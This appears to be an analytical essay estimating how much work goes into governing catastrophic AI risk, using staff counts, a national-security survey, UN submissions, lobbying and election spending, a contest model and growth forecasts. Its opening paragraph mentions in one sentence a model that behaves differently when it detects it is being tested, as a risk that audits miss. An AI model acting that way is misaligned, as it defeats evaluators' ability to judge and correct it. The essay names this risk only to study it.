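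Work on ethics and rights leaves out much of catastrophic risk, however. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. It won't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Many audits also examine products already in use, which is too late for a model that could do serious damage inside the company training it. Incident reporting helps regulators learn from accidents, but after a catastrophe there may be no chance to apply the lessons.

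These organisations may also compete for officials' attention. According to Segerie, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda of a recent G7 meeting, and the ministers' declaration included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. This looks like competition, though the ministers might have left out loss of control even if child safety hadn't been on the agenda. Segerie also cites a 2025 report by Seismic, which suggests that people come to worry about AI risk through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. If so, a campaign about chatbots and children could make a minister more willing to hear about loss of control.

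### Industry compliance

Compliance staff turn rules into company procedures. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents to the government. The employees who write those protocols and file those reports are doing catastrophic-risk governance, unlike a bank employee who documents a credit-scoring model. The two laws cover only a few large developers, so probably only a small fraction of AI compliance staff count.

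Compliance staff mostly do what the law requires, so they don't cover what legislators leave out. SB 53's supporters gave up a requirement for third-party audits to keep the bill moving, so companies don't have to arrange any under that law. Voluntary work fills only some of the gaps. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its competitors would have scored only 59%.

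McAleese's list includes only 20 FTEs at AI companies, so discounting compliance work barely changes his total. Discounting it does more to weaken the common impression that AI policy is already crowded.

Industry accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, according to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Another 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. Some of this was lobbying against regulation, and the people who did it should be counted as opponents of governance, not as people working on it.

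### National security

National-security officials test whether models can help with hacking or weapons, protect models from theft, and restrict exports of advanced AI chips. Testing and theft protection directly reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse. Export controls are harder to classify. The United States would want to keep the best chips away from rival armed forces even if AI posed no catastrophic risk, so most work on export controls doesn't count as governance of that risk. The controls could still lower the risk by slowing a reckless developer, or raise it by making rivals race harder.

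The best recent evidence of what people in this field think is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

Respondents ranked what they considered the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and disinformation for 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each in the top three for 39%.

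They were also worried about loss of control. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrongly gives 33% as the share of respondents who expected this. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. Among those who also stated the highest risk they would accept, 61% thought the actual risk was at or above that limit.

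These figures can't be generalised to all national-security staff. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They acknowledge that this may have overrepresented people interested in AI risk, and 93% of the sample had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

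The survey also recorded what people believe, not how they spend their time. Respondents complained that the government can't test AI systems independently and has no process for acting on a warning that control is being lost. So these agencies may have a lot of concern about catastrophe but few jobs that deal with it. Still, the survey suggests that the relevance share for national security depends heavily on whether misuse counts. Including catastrophic misuse adds the people who test models for help with biological weapons, most of whom would be excluded if only loss of control counted.

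Some national-security work may increase catastrophic AI risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The work of an official who deploys models faster to follow that strategy has a relevance share of zero at best.

Interest in security doesn't always lead to interest in loss of control either. Segerie found that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, helped him discuss cyberattacks with ministers' advisers, but that the conversation usually didn't move on to loss of control.

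Still, a small share of a large group's time can add up to a lot of work. As a hypothetical example, if 3,000 officials around the world spent 5% of their time on catastrophic misuse, they would add 150 FTEs to governance. McAleese's list has very few such officials, so discounting the organizations on it without adding people from outside it will make governance look smaller than it is.

### The submissions to the United Nations

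Another way to estimate how much AI policy work deals with catastrophe is to count how often policy bodies mention it. Segerie and his team searched for exact words in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, an international forum on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions (34%), "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. Segerie concluded that almost nobody had raised existential risk.

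An exact search misses anyone who describes the danger in different words. One commenter had a language model check every submission for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar concerns, and it found 108, or 7%. Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, and added the new figure to his post. But he pointed out that people who worry about loss of control aren't always worried about human survival. With another model's help, he went through 64 submissions that his own software had tagged as being about AI that pursues its own goals. He found mentions of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence in about nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions.

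After this correction, about 7% of submissions mentioned loss of control and under 1% used explicitly existential language. Both figures depend on a language model's judgement. The second may be a little low, since Segerie reread only 64 submissions and the commenter's model had flagged 108. Segerie acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome, because his think tank does the kind of advocacy he wants funders to support.

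For estimating headcount, the 7% figure is more useful than the 1% figure, because people can work on preventing loss of control without mentioning extinction. But it is a share of documents, not working time, so a short letter from a volunteer group counts as much as a submission from a government with hundreds of AI staff. It also leaves out work on catastrophic misuse and groups that hide their concern. Even if the true share were two or three times as high, most AI policy work would still have little to do with catastrophe. McAleese chose bodies that had some connection with AI safety, so the share among them should be higher.

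### Recounting the governance list

An employee of the Leverhulme Centre thought that about a quarter of its listed staff were relevant. Six broad bodies together have 130 of the 489 FTEs: Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace, the European AI Office, the AI Now Institute, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. If only a quarter of those 130 FTEs were relevant, the total would fall by 97.5 to about 392, and the corrected total of 500 would fall to about 403.

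The one-quarter share could be badly wrong for the European AI Office, which has 50 of the 130 FTEs. The Office was due to start enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The code of practice for those rules calls for developers of the most capable models to assess risks such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. Officials who enforce these rules easily pass the test, but staff who promote AI research and adoption in Europe don't. McAleese tried to leave such staff out. If he succeeded, the share should be close to 100%, and the total would be about 429 instead of 392.

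For the other five:

- **Leverhulme.** By the employee's account, much of the relevant quarter belongs to a programme that mainly evaluates AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. Counting those evaluators as technical staff might leave only a tenth of the centre in governance.
- **CSET.** It studies AI and national security, including China's military use of AI. A quarter is probably too low if catastrophic misuse counts, and may be too high if only loss of control does.
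- **Ada Lovelace.** Most of its research on how to regulate and audit AI would probably go ahead with no catastrophic risk, but some of it could be useful for more dangerous systems.
- **AI Now.** It concentrates on corporate power, workers and surveillance, so a quarter looks high. Someone who is worried about permanent AI-backed tyranny might count more of the work on surveillance.
- **Stanford HAI.** McAleese lists only 5 FTEs at what is a much larger institute, so he has almost certainly discounted it already.

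The table below gives illustrative low and high shares for each body. The low shares include only work that would change if catastrophic risk were zero. The high shares also include by-products such as audit powers, and are based on the assumption that McAleese had already discounted the AI Office and HAI.

| Body | Listed FTEs | Low share | Low total | High share | High total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
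| European AI Office | 50 | 40% | 20 | 100% | 50 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | 10% | 2.5 | 40% | 10 |
| CSET | 20 | 20% | 4 | 70% | 14 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | 0% | 0 | 30% | 4.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | 0% | 0 | 20% | 3 |
| Stanford HAI | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 100% | 5 |
| All six | 130 | 21% | 27 | 67% | 86.5 |

With these shares, the whole list comes to between 386 and about 445 FTEs. The figure of 392 is near the bottom of that range, mostly because it includes so few of the AI Office's FTEs.

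All these totals are too generous because they count the other 39 bodies in full. One of them, Encode AI, also campaigns on intimate images. Counting a quarter of the staff at the six broad bodies gives a total of 392 FTEs, but this would fall to about 320 if, on average, 80% of the work at the other 39 counted. It is also unfair to compare 392 with the 604 technical FTEs, which have not been discounted.

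### What broad coalitions can win

Many people who work on AI policy would object that this kind of sorting undervalues allies. There are few specialists in catastrophic risk, and politicians respond to large groups of voters and officials. Some of the most useful developments in AI governance depended on people this sorting would exclude.

The clearest example is the defeat in 2025 of a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans had proposed as part of a large budget bill. Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, and California alone had 20 laws and 30 pending proposals at stake, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

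Opposition to the moratorium on state AI enforcement was broad. 80,000 Hours lists child-safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. StateScoop, a news site about state government, reports that more than 260 legislators signed a letter about dangers ranging from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination. The attorneys general wrote about "known harms associated with AI". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

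Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53. The moratorium would probably have made that law unenforceable, so people mostly concerned with scams, children and copyright protected one of the few American laws aimed at catastrophic risk. Specialists probably could not have done this alone. McAleese's list includes only 79 FTEs at advocacy organisations worldwide, and several of those organisations don't work on American policy.

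The victory was harder to win than the vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading opponent, had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz said the compromise "protected kids and protected the rights of creative artists" and would have passed easily if Blackburn hadn't backed out. If the deal had held, some members of the coalition might have got much of what they wanted, but a law like SB 53 probably wouldn't have been exempt. Broad allies are less reliable when a compromise can meet their goals without addressing catastrophic risk.

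Such a coalition still adds very little to a headcount. If 300 organisations each gave two weeks of one person's time to the campaign, the total would be 600 weeks, or about 12 years of full-time work, and those staff would then return to other subjects. Adding 12 FTEs to governance for one year would hardly change the ratio.

Allies' influence belongs mainly in k, because a specialist who can call on 40 attorneys general gets more done than one who can't. If allies double k for governance, one more specialist among 392 adds 2k/392, as much as she would add in a field half that size without allies. Allies therefore make governance a better choice for her without making it more neglected.

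## Comparing advocates with industry lobbyists

Supporters of AI regulation often call governance neglected because industry lobbyists vastly outnumber advocates. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists in the United States who worked on AI at least once in 2025. The same year, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, counted fewer than 60 full-time advocates for AI governance in the country. That makes about 64 lobbyists for every advocate. But the two counts follow very different rules, and even a correct ratio would not show that one more advocate does a lot of good.

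### The lobbyists

Federal lobbyists have to file reports on what they lobby about. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House of Representatives' copies for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had mentioned at least one of these in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Nine in ten of the 2025 group had mentioned AI itself.

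Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, lobbying can also be measured by counting each pair of lobbyist and client. There were 6,110 pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 5,016 of them (82%). The other 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

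The figure of 5,016 lobbyists is much too high as a measure of the opposition. Someone who mentioned AI in one report counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else, and according to the study, these people lobby on many issues. Many clients also have no obvious interest in catastrophic risk. Netflix and the medical-device maker Medtronic had 30 AI lobbyists each, but the companies probably cared more about copyright and device approvals than about whether AI developers report dangerous incidents. Other clients want the government's help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning a supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A few corporate clients lobby for safety rules.

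Lobbying revenue gives a rough idea of the time involved. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is about $21,000 for each of the 6,110 pairs. If a full-time lobbyist costs $400,000 a year, which is a guess, each pair represents about 5% of one person's time, and the 5,016 corporate pairs amount to about 250 full-time lobbyists. If a fifth of their work opposed rules on catastrophic risk, the opposition would be about 50 FTEs.

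Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the $130 million may exclude companies' in-house lobbyists. The search also missed lobbying in state capitals and reports that used vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres. Even so, the organised federal opposition was probably equivalent to a few hundred full-time people at most.

### The advocates

Green-Lowe worked from staff pages and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. This gave him 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

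Green-Lowe left out government employees, professors without a link to an institute, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He also excluded his own group's 10 staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting them all as advocates would bring the total only to about 66. Some researchers also brief officials. When he assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective as specialists, the ratio fell to just under three to one.

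These figures are hard to check because he kept the list private to protect organisations that prefer a low profile. He also had a stake in the result, since most of the field's large donors had turned his group down and he was arguing that researchers should move into advocacy. But McAleese's 2025 list has 79 FTEs at advocacy organisations worldwide, so a figure near 60 for the United States is plausible. Neither man adjusted his count for people's work on other AI issues, so both totals are somewhat too high for catastrophic risk.

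Comparing 5,016 lobbyists with 56 advocates therefore counts industry by subject and advocates by goal. Counting both by subject gives 5,016 corporate pairs and 1,094 others, a ratio of 4.6 to one. Counting both by goal, using the rough estimates above, gives between 50 and 250 opponents and 56 advocates, a ratio between about even and 4.5 to one. Industry still has the advantage on most of these figures, but it is far smaller than 64 to one.

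Access to officials is another measure, and perhaps a more relevant one. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, senior European Commission officials held seven meetings with industry in 2023 for each one with civil society. Google alone had 10 meetings, while all civil society groups together had 12. The EU was settling the AI Act that year, so other years may look different. It is also unclear from the count how many of the 12 civil society meetings dealt with catastrophic risk.

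#### The climate comparison

Segerie estimates that AI safety advocacy is about a hundredth the size of the movement that fought climate change. He doesn't give a headcount for either. If he is right and the same ratio holds in the United States, Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would correspond to about 5,600 people working on climate.

A hundredfold difference would be a serious argument for someone choosing between AI and climate, but it doesn't help someone choose between governance and alignment, because the number of climate advocates, like the number of capabilities researchers, is the same whichever of the two it is compared with. The climate movement has also had decades to grow and deals with many industries, so its size shows how large an advocacy movement can become, but not how many people AI governance needs.

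### What the companies spend

AI lobbying has been growing by more than a third a year. Bloomberg Government put revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at a record $37.2 million, up 38% on a year earlier. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36%. The two figures come from different series, since a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the record reported for the end of that year. The later analysis probably covers more kinds of payment, so the jump between the two quarters may not be real.

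The companies' own reports are easier to compare over time. The table shows their spending on federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January to March | April to June | July to September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

The first-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Munis (2026), *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. Subtracting them from the half-year totals in PYMNTS gives the second-quarter figures. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, reported $2.15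 million that quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the amounts in the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting rules.

By comparison, 56 advocates would cost $5.6 million a year at $100,000 each, the conversion that 80,000 Hours uses. Meta spent more than that in every quarter. But the companies' totals cover all their lobbying. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company spent more in early 2025 than in early 2026. Meta's place at the top of the table is therefore weak evidence of opposition to catastrophic-risk rules.

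### How to class Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest company to place on either the advocates' or the industry's side. It lobbies on AI safety standards and backed an Illinois bill, SB3261, that would make developers publish safety plans and would create a system for reporting catastrophic incidents. OpenAI backed a rival Illinois bill that would spare developers from liability even when their models contribute to 100 deaths or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Munis. Advocates who support SB3261 gain an ally in Anthropic, which has far more money than their own organisations.

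Much of Anthropic's lobbying has other aims, however. In early 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its lobbying reports for that quarter list military procurement, supply-chain risk and permits for energy infrastructure (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Even "export controls" may refer to chips for China or, after June, to the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's own models. The company also belongs to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbies for the industry.

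Whether Anthropic is counted as an advocate or as part of industry matters because there are so few advocates. Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in nine months, or about $7.5 million a year. Counting all of it as advocacy would more than double the $5.6 million estimated for advocates, but removing it from industry's side would barely reduce the opposition. Splitting the money by issue is more accurate. If 30% of Anthropic's lobbying supported rules on catastrophic risk, 10% opposed them and 60% concerned other business, $2.3 million a year would count as advocacy and $0.75 million as opposition. Those percentages are invented, and nobody outside the company can replace them with real ones, because lobbying reports don't show how much a client spends on each issue or which position it takes.

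A company's request puts the same pressure on an official whatever its motive. Some people would still count none of this money, since a company may support a rule because it already complies and its rivals don't, or because it hopes to avoid a stricter one. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic can change its position when its interests change. Advocates can welcome its help on one bill without counting on it for the next.

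The same method applies to other companies. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for advanced models in the third quarter, and some of what they asked for may have been useful.

### The 2026 elections

AI money in politics goes to elections as well as lobbying. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, wants light federal rules that apply nationwide. Public First wants stricter regulation. Their totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

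| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. The table leaves out Meta's own election groups, which focus on state politics, and smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million against two candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that both candidates lost.

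So the network that favours stricter rules outspent its main rival, which counts against the claim that governance has no money. At $100,000 per worker, Public First's $63 million would pay 630 full-time people for a year, more than McAleese's whole non-technical list. A headcount would miss nearly all of this spending. But most of the money was for a single election, almost a quarter went on one primary that Bores lost, and candidates often campaign on jobs or data centres even when their backers worry about catastrophe. A donor should count this money separately from the steady funding that pays advocates' salaries.

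Public First is also less tied to Anthropic's corporate money than its reputation suggests. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to the network, but barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The win rates are poor evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates backed by AI money often lost close contests. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called. Groups linked to Leading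 the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these defeats don't show that voters favored AI regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) stresses voters' anger at the technology industry but also acknowledges the strong national swing. The clearest contest between the two networks was Bores's primary, where the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

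The networks also agree on some things. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after the governor secured weaker reporting rules and smaller penalties, then spent $8 million against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the main dispute as whether a federal standard should override state laws. Counting all of Leading the Future's spending as opposition to any safety rules would overstate that opposition.

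### A simple contest model

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that industry really does outnumber advocates by a wide margin. The next question is how much one more advocate would add. Economists often model a contest by making each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If A is the number of full-time advocates and L the number of full-time opponents, then

chance of success = A / (A + L)

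and one more advocate adds about L / (A + L)² to that chance. The table applies this to several pairs of numbers, including the estimates of 50 and 250 opponents.

| Advocates (A) | Opponents (L) | Chance of success | Added by one more advocate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10,032 | 0.6% | 0.010 |
| 60 | 5,016 | 1.2% | 0.019 |
| 120 | 5,016 | 2.3% | 0.019 |
| 60 | 250 | 19% | 0.26 |
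| 60 | 50 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 120 | 50 | 71% | 0.17 |
| 60 | 25 | 71% | 0.34 |

With 60 advocates and 5,016 opponents, one more advocate adds about 0.02 percentage points. If industry doubles the number of opponents to 10,032, she adds only half as much. Under this model, we should therefore expect less from an additional advocate as industry's lead grows. More opposition makes her more valuable only while advocates outnumber opponents, as when the number of opponents (L) rises from 25 to 50.

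The model also weakens the usual argument for joining a small field. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the number of advocates would halve the value of the next one. In this model, with 5,016 opponents, going from 60 advocates to 120 barely changes what the next one adds, because advocates are still a tiny share of the total. Returns are nearly linear, so a low headcount is no reason to favour the area. Headcount does matter when the sides are closer to even. Against 50 opponents, the next advocate adds 0.41 points if there are already 60 and 0.17 if there are 120.

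The result therefore depends heavily on L, the number of opponents. Reducing L from 5,016 to 250 makes one more advocate 13 times as valuable, so an error in L could easily matter more than the difference in size between governance and technical research.

Laws are also easier to block than to pass. A federal bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose each person on the blocking side therefore counts three times. With 60 advocates and 250 opponents, the advocates' chance of passing a new law falls to 7%, and one more advocate adds 0.11 percentage points. If they are instead blocking a bill, such as a ban on state AI laws, their chance is 42% and one more advocate adds 0.40 points. The same advocate would therefore do more than three times as much good defending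 existing laws as trying to pass new ones.

Actual results suggest that 5,016 is a poor value for L. At that value, advocates should win about one contest in 85. Yet opponents of the federal moratorium defeated it in 2025, and California and New York passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk. The advocates had many allies in the moratorium fight, which effectively raises A, and people notice successful campaigns more than failed ones. Still, three wins of this size would be surprising if the odds were close to one in 85.

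Those state laws also show a weakness in the model, which treats success as all or nothing. New York's law survived in a weaker form, and California's lost its requirement for outside audits. Industry may get most of what it wants by changing a bill, and an extra advocate may do most of her good by keeping one important clause in it.

### When the model fails

#### Requests that nobody opposes

If L is zero, the formula implies that one advocate has a 100% chance of success and a second adds nothing. In practice, an unopposed request can fail because nobody has made it to the right official. Green-Lowe said that in December 2024 he met with staff from at least five congressional offices, some on the Judiciary Committee, who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

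The limit is then how many meetings advocates can hold, and the number of corporate lobbyists in Washington hardly matters. If 1,000 officials need a briefing and each advocate can manage 50 a year, each of the first 20 advocates is fully useful, and a shortage of people is a good reason to join.

#### Issues that few officials know about

Loss of control is still a new subject for most politicians. By Segerie's count, about 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed it or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. He also credits one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI with getting a cross-party group of Canadian MPs on record about the risk and prompting parliamentary hearings.

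Advocacy on an issue like this affects whether officials have an opinion at all, and opponents may not have organised yet. The first few advocates can therefore achieve much more than one would expect from A / (A + L). This advantage may not last. Bores's state bill helped to attract $8 million in spending against him, and other politicians who take up the subject may face similar opposition.

#### Public opinion on one side

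A legislator who expects voters to punish her for siding with AI companies may ignore a large number of lobbyists. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans supported regulating AI. In a November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

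Public opinion helps less with the details. Almost everyone can support "regulation" without agreeing on what it should require, and voters in 2026 were often thinking of data centres, jobs or children. Few of them will notice whether a law requires outside audits of developers. Lobbyists have the most influence over clauses like that, so the contest model probably fits those decisions better than it fits the final vote on a popular bill.

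## Forecasting the effort still to come

A headcount includes only the people working in an area now, but those who join later will work on the same problems. If 5,000 people are about to enter governance, it is much less neglected than its present staff of about 500 suggests. How much less depends on whether the newcomers can do the same work. If a researcher doesn't find a flaw in a training method in 2026, someone else may find it in 2029, but someone who arrives in 2029 can't influence a vote held in 2027.

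In the formula for logarithmic returns, R should therefore include all the work done by the time the results matter. Suppose an area has had 1,000 person-years of work and will get another 9,000 before dangerous systems arrive. One more person-year then adds about k/10,000. Using only the work done so far would give k/1,000, which is ten times too high.

### Work that can't wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct research on a distant risk is usually better done later, because the distant future is hard to predict. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was more serious, that regulating AI research would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that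 specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

He also gave reasons to do some work early:

- **Course setting:** if a field is heading in the wrong direction, redirecting it sooner wastes less effort.
- **Self-improvement:** skills, efficient organisations and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- **Growth:** an hour spent on recruiting early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
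- **Serial depth:** some projects have stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason.

By these criteria, much advocacy benefits from an early start. Ord counts political influence and a cause's advocates as general-purpose resources, which keep their value even if people were wrong about which risk is most serious. A congressional aide who trusts an advocate will probably take her call whether it is about biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Detailed policy design is more like direct research. Someone who drafted a licensing scheme for advanced AI in 2014 would have had to guess what kind of system it would apply to.

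Segerie argues that a crisis leads to new rules only if officials already understand the danger and advocates have already built relationships with them. His think tank tried to use the attention that followed Mythos, but he admits it was too slow. Hiring more staff afterwards could not have fixed this.

Some alignment research can't wait either. Suppose it takes four years to work out how models acquire goals, three to turn the theory into a training method, and two to test the method. If dangerous systems are ten years away, this work has to begin within a year, even if many more researchers are available by year eight. AI systems that do alignment research might shorten these stages, and would add to the technical effort.

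Early work is not automatically worth more, though. One reader of Ord's essay suggested that an early researcher does a larger share of the total work. Another replied that early researchers also take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel. They do cancel under logarithmic returns, as long as the early and later work are both finished in time.

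The first reader had a better argument, which is that nobody knows how much time there is. Suppose that dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in five years, after 5,000 person-years of work, or in 20 years, after 50,000. A person-year of research done today counts in both cases, and its expected value is half of k/5,000 plus half of k/50,000, or 0.00011k. A person-year done ten years from now counts only in the second case and is worth 0.00001k. The early work is worth 11 times as much, mostly because work done later might not be finished in time.

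Ord relied on an expert survey whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building the movement to specialist technical work. Twelve years later, Segerie thinks a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away. If he is right, nearsightedness is now a weak reason to postpone alignment research. Recruiting students who need five years of training has also become less attractive.

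### Extrapolating the headcounts

McAleese fitted curves to the growth of both fields. An exponential curve fitted technical research best, with FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. A straight line fitted non-technical work well from 2010 to 2025, although growth seemed to accelerate around 2023. A reader thought the technical curve was starting to flatten. McAleese replied that it was only September, so his list didn't yet include organisations that would start later in 2025.

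These curves mostly show when the organisations were founded, because McAleese assumed that each one had its 2025 headcount from its first year. They also can't show whether the recent acceleration in governance will last, which greatly affects any forecast.

Suppose that technical research starts with 600 people in September 2025 and grows by 21% a year. McAleese's totals for governance, 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025, imply growth of 71% a year. If both rates continue, then after t years

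technical = 600 × 1.21^t

governance = 500 × 1.71^t

The two are equal when t is about 0.53, so governance would have overtaken technical research around the end of March 2026. But going from 100 people to 500 in three years is also an average increase of 133 people a year. If governance keeps adding 133 people a year, the gap narrows from 100 to about 92 in the first ten months and then widens, so governance never catches up.

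| September | Technical, 21% a year | Governance, 71% a year | Governance, 133 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| 2026 | 726 | 855 | 633 |
| 2028 | 1,063 | 2,500 | 900 |
| 2030 | 1,556 | 7,310 | 1,167 |

The 71% is almost certainly too high, because McAleese used broader rules in 2025 than in 2022. The two corrections worked out earlier use the same two lists but give lower rates. If his 2022 totals were right and only new organisations have added people since, technical research grew by 20% a year and governance by 43%, and governance would overtake technical research in about a year. If every organisation has always been its present size, the rates are 16% and 18%, and governance would overtake in about nine years.

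For a long-term project, total effort matters more than when one field overtakes the other. Technical researchers would do about 5,000 person-years of work between 2025 and 2030. Governance staff would do about 4,200 if they add 133 people a year, or 12,700 if they grow by 71% a year. If we ignore earlier work and assume the same k for both fields, one more person-year does 1.2 times as much good in governance as in technical research when governance adds 133 people a year. When governance grows by 71% a year, one more person-year does 2.5 times as much good in technical research as in governance.

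The choice of curve hardly matters for near-term decisions. In the first year after September 2025, governance staff would do 570 person-years of work under linear growth and 660 under 71% growth. Someone working on a bill that a legislature will settle within a year can mostly ignore the headcount in 2030.

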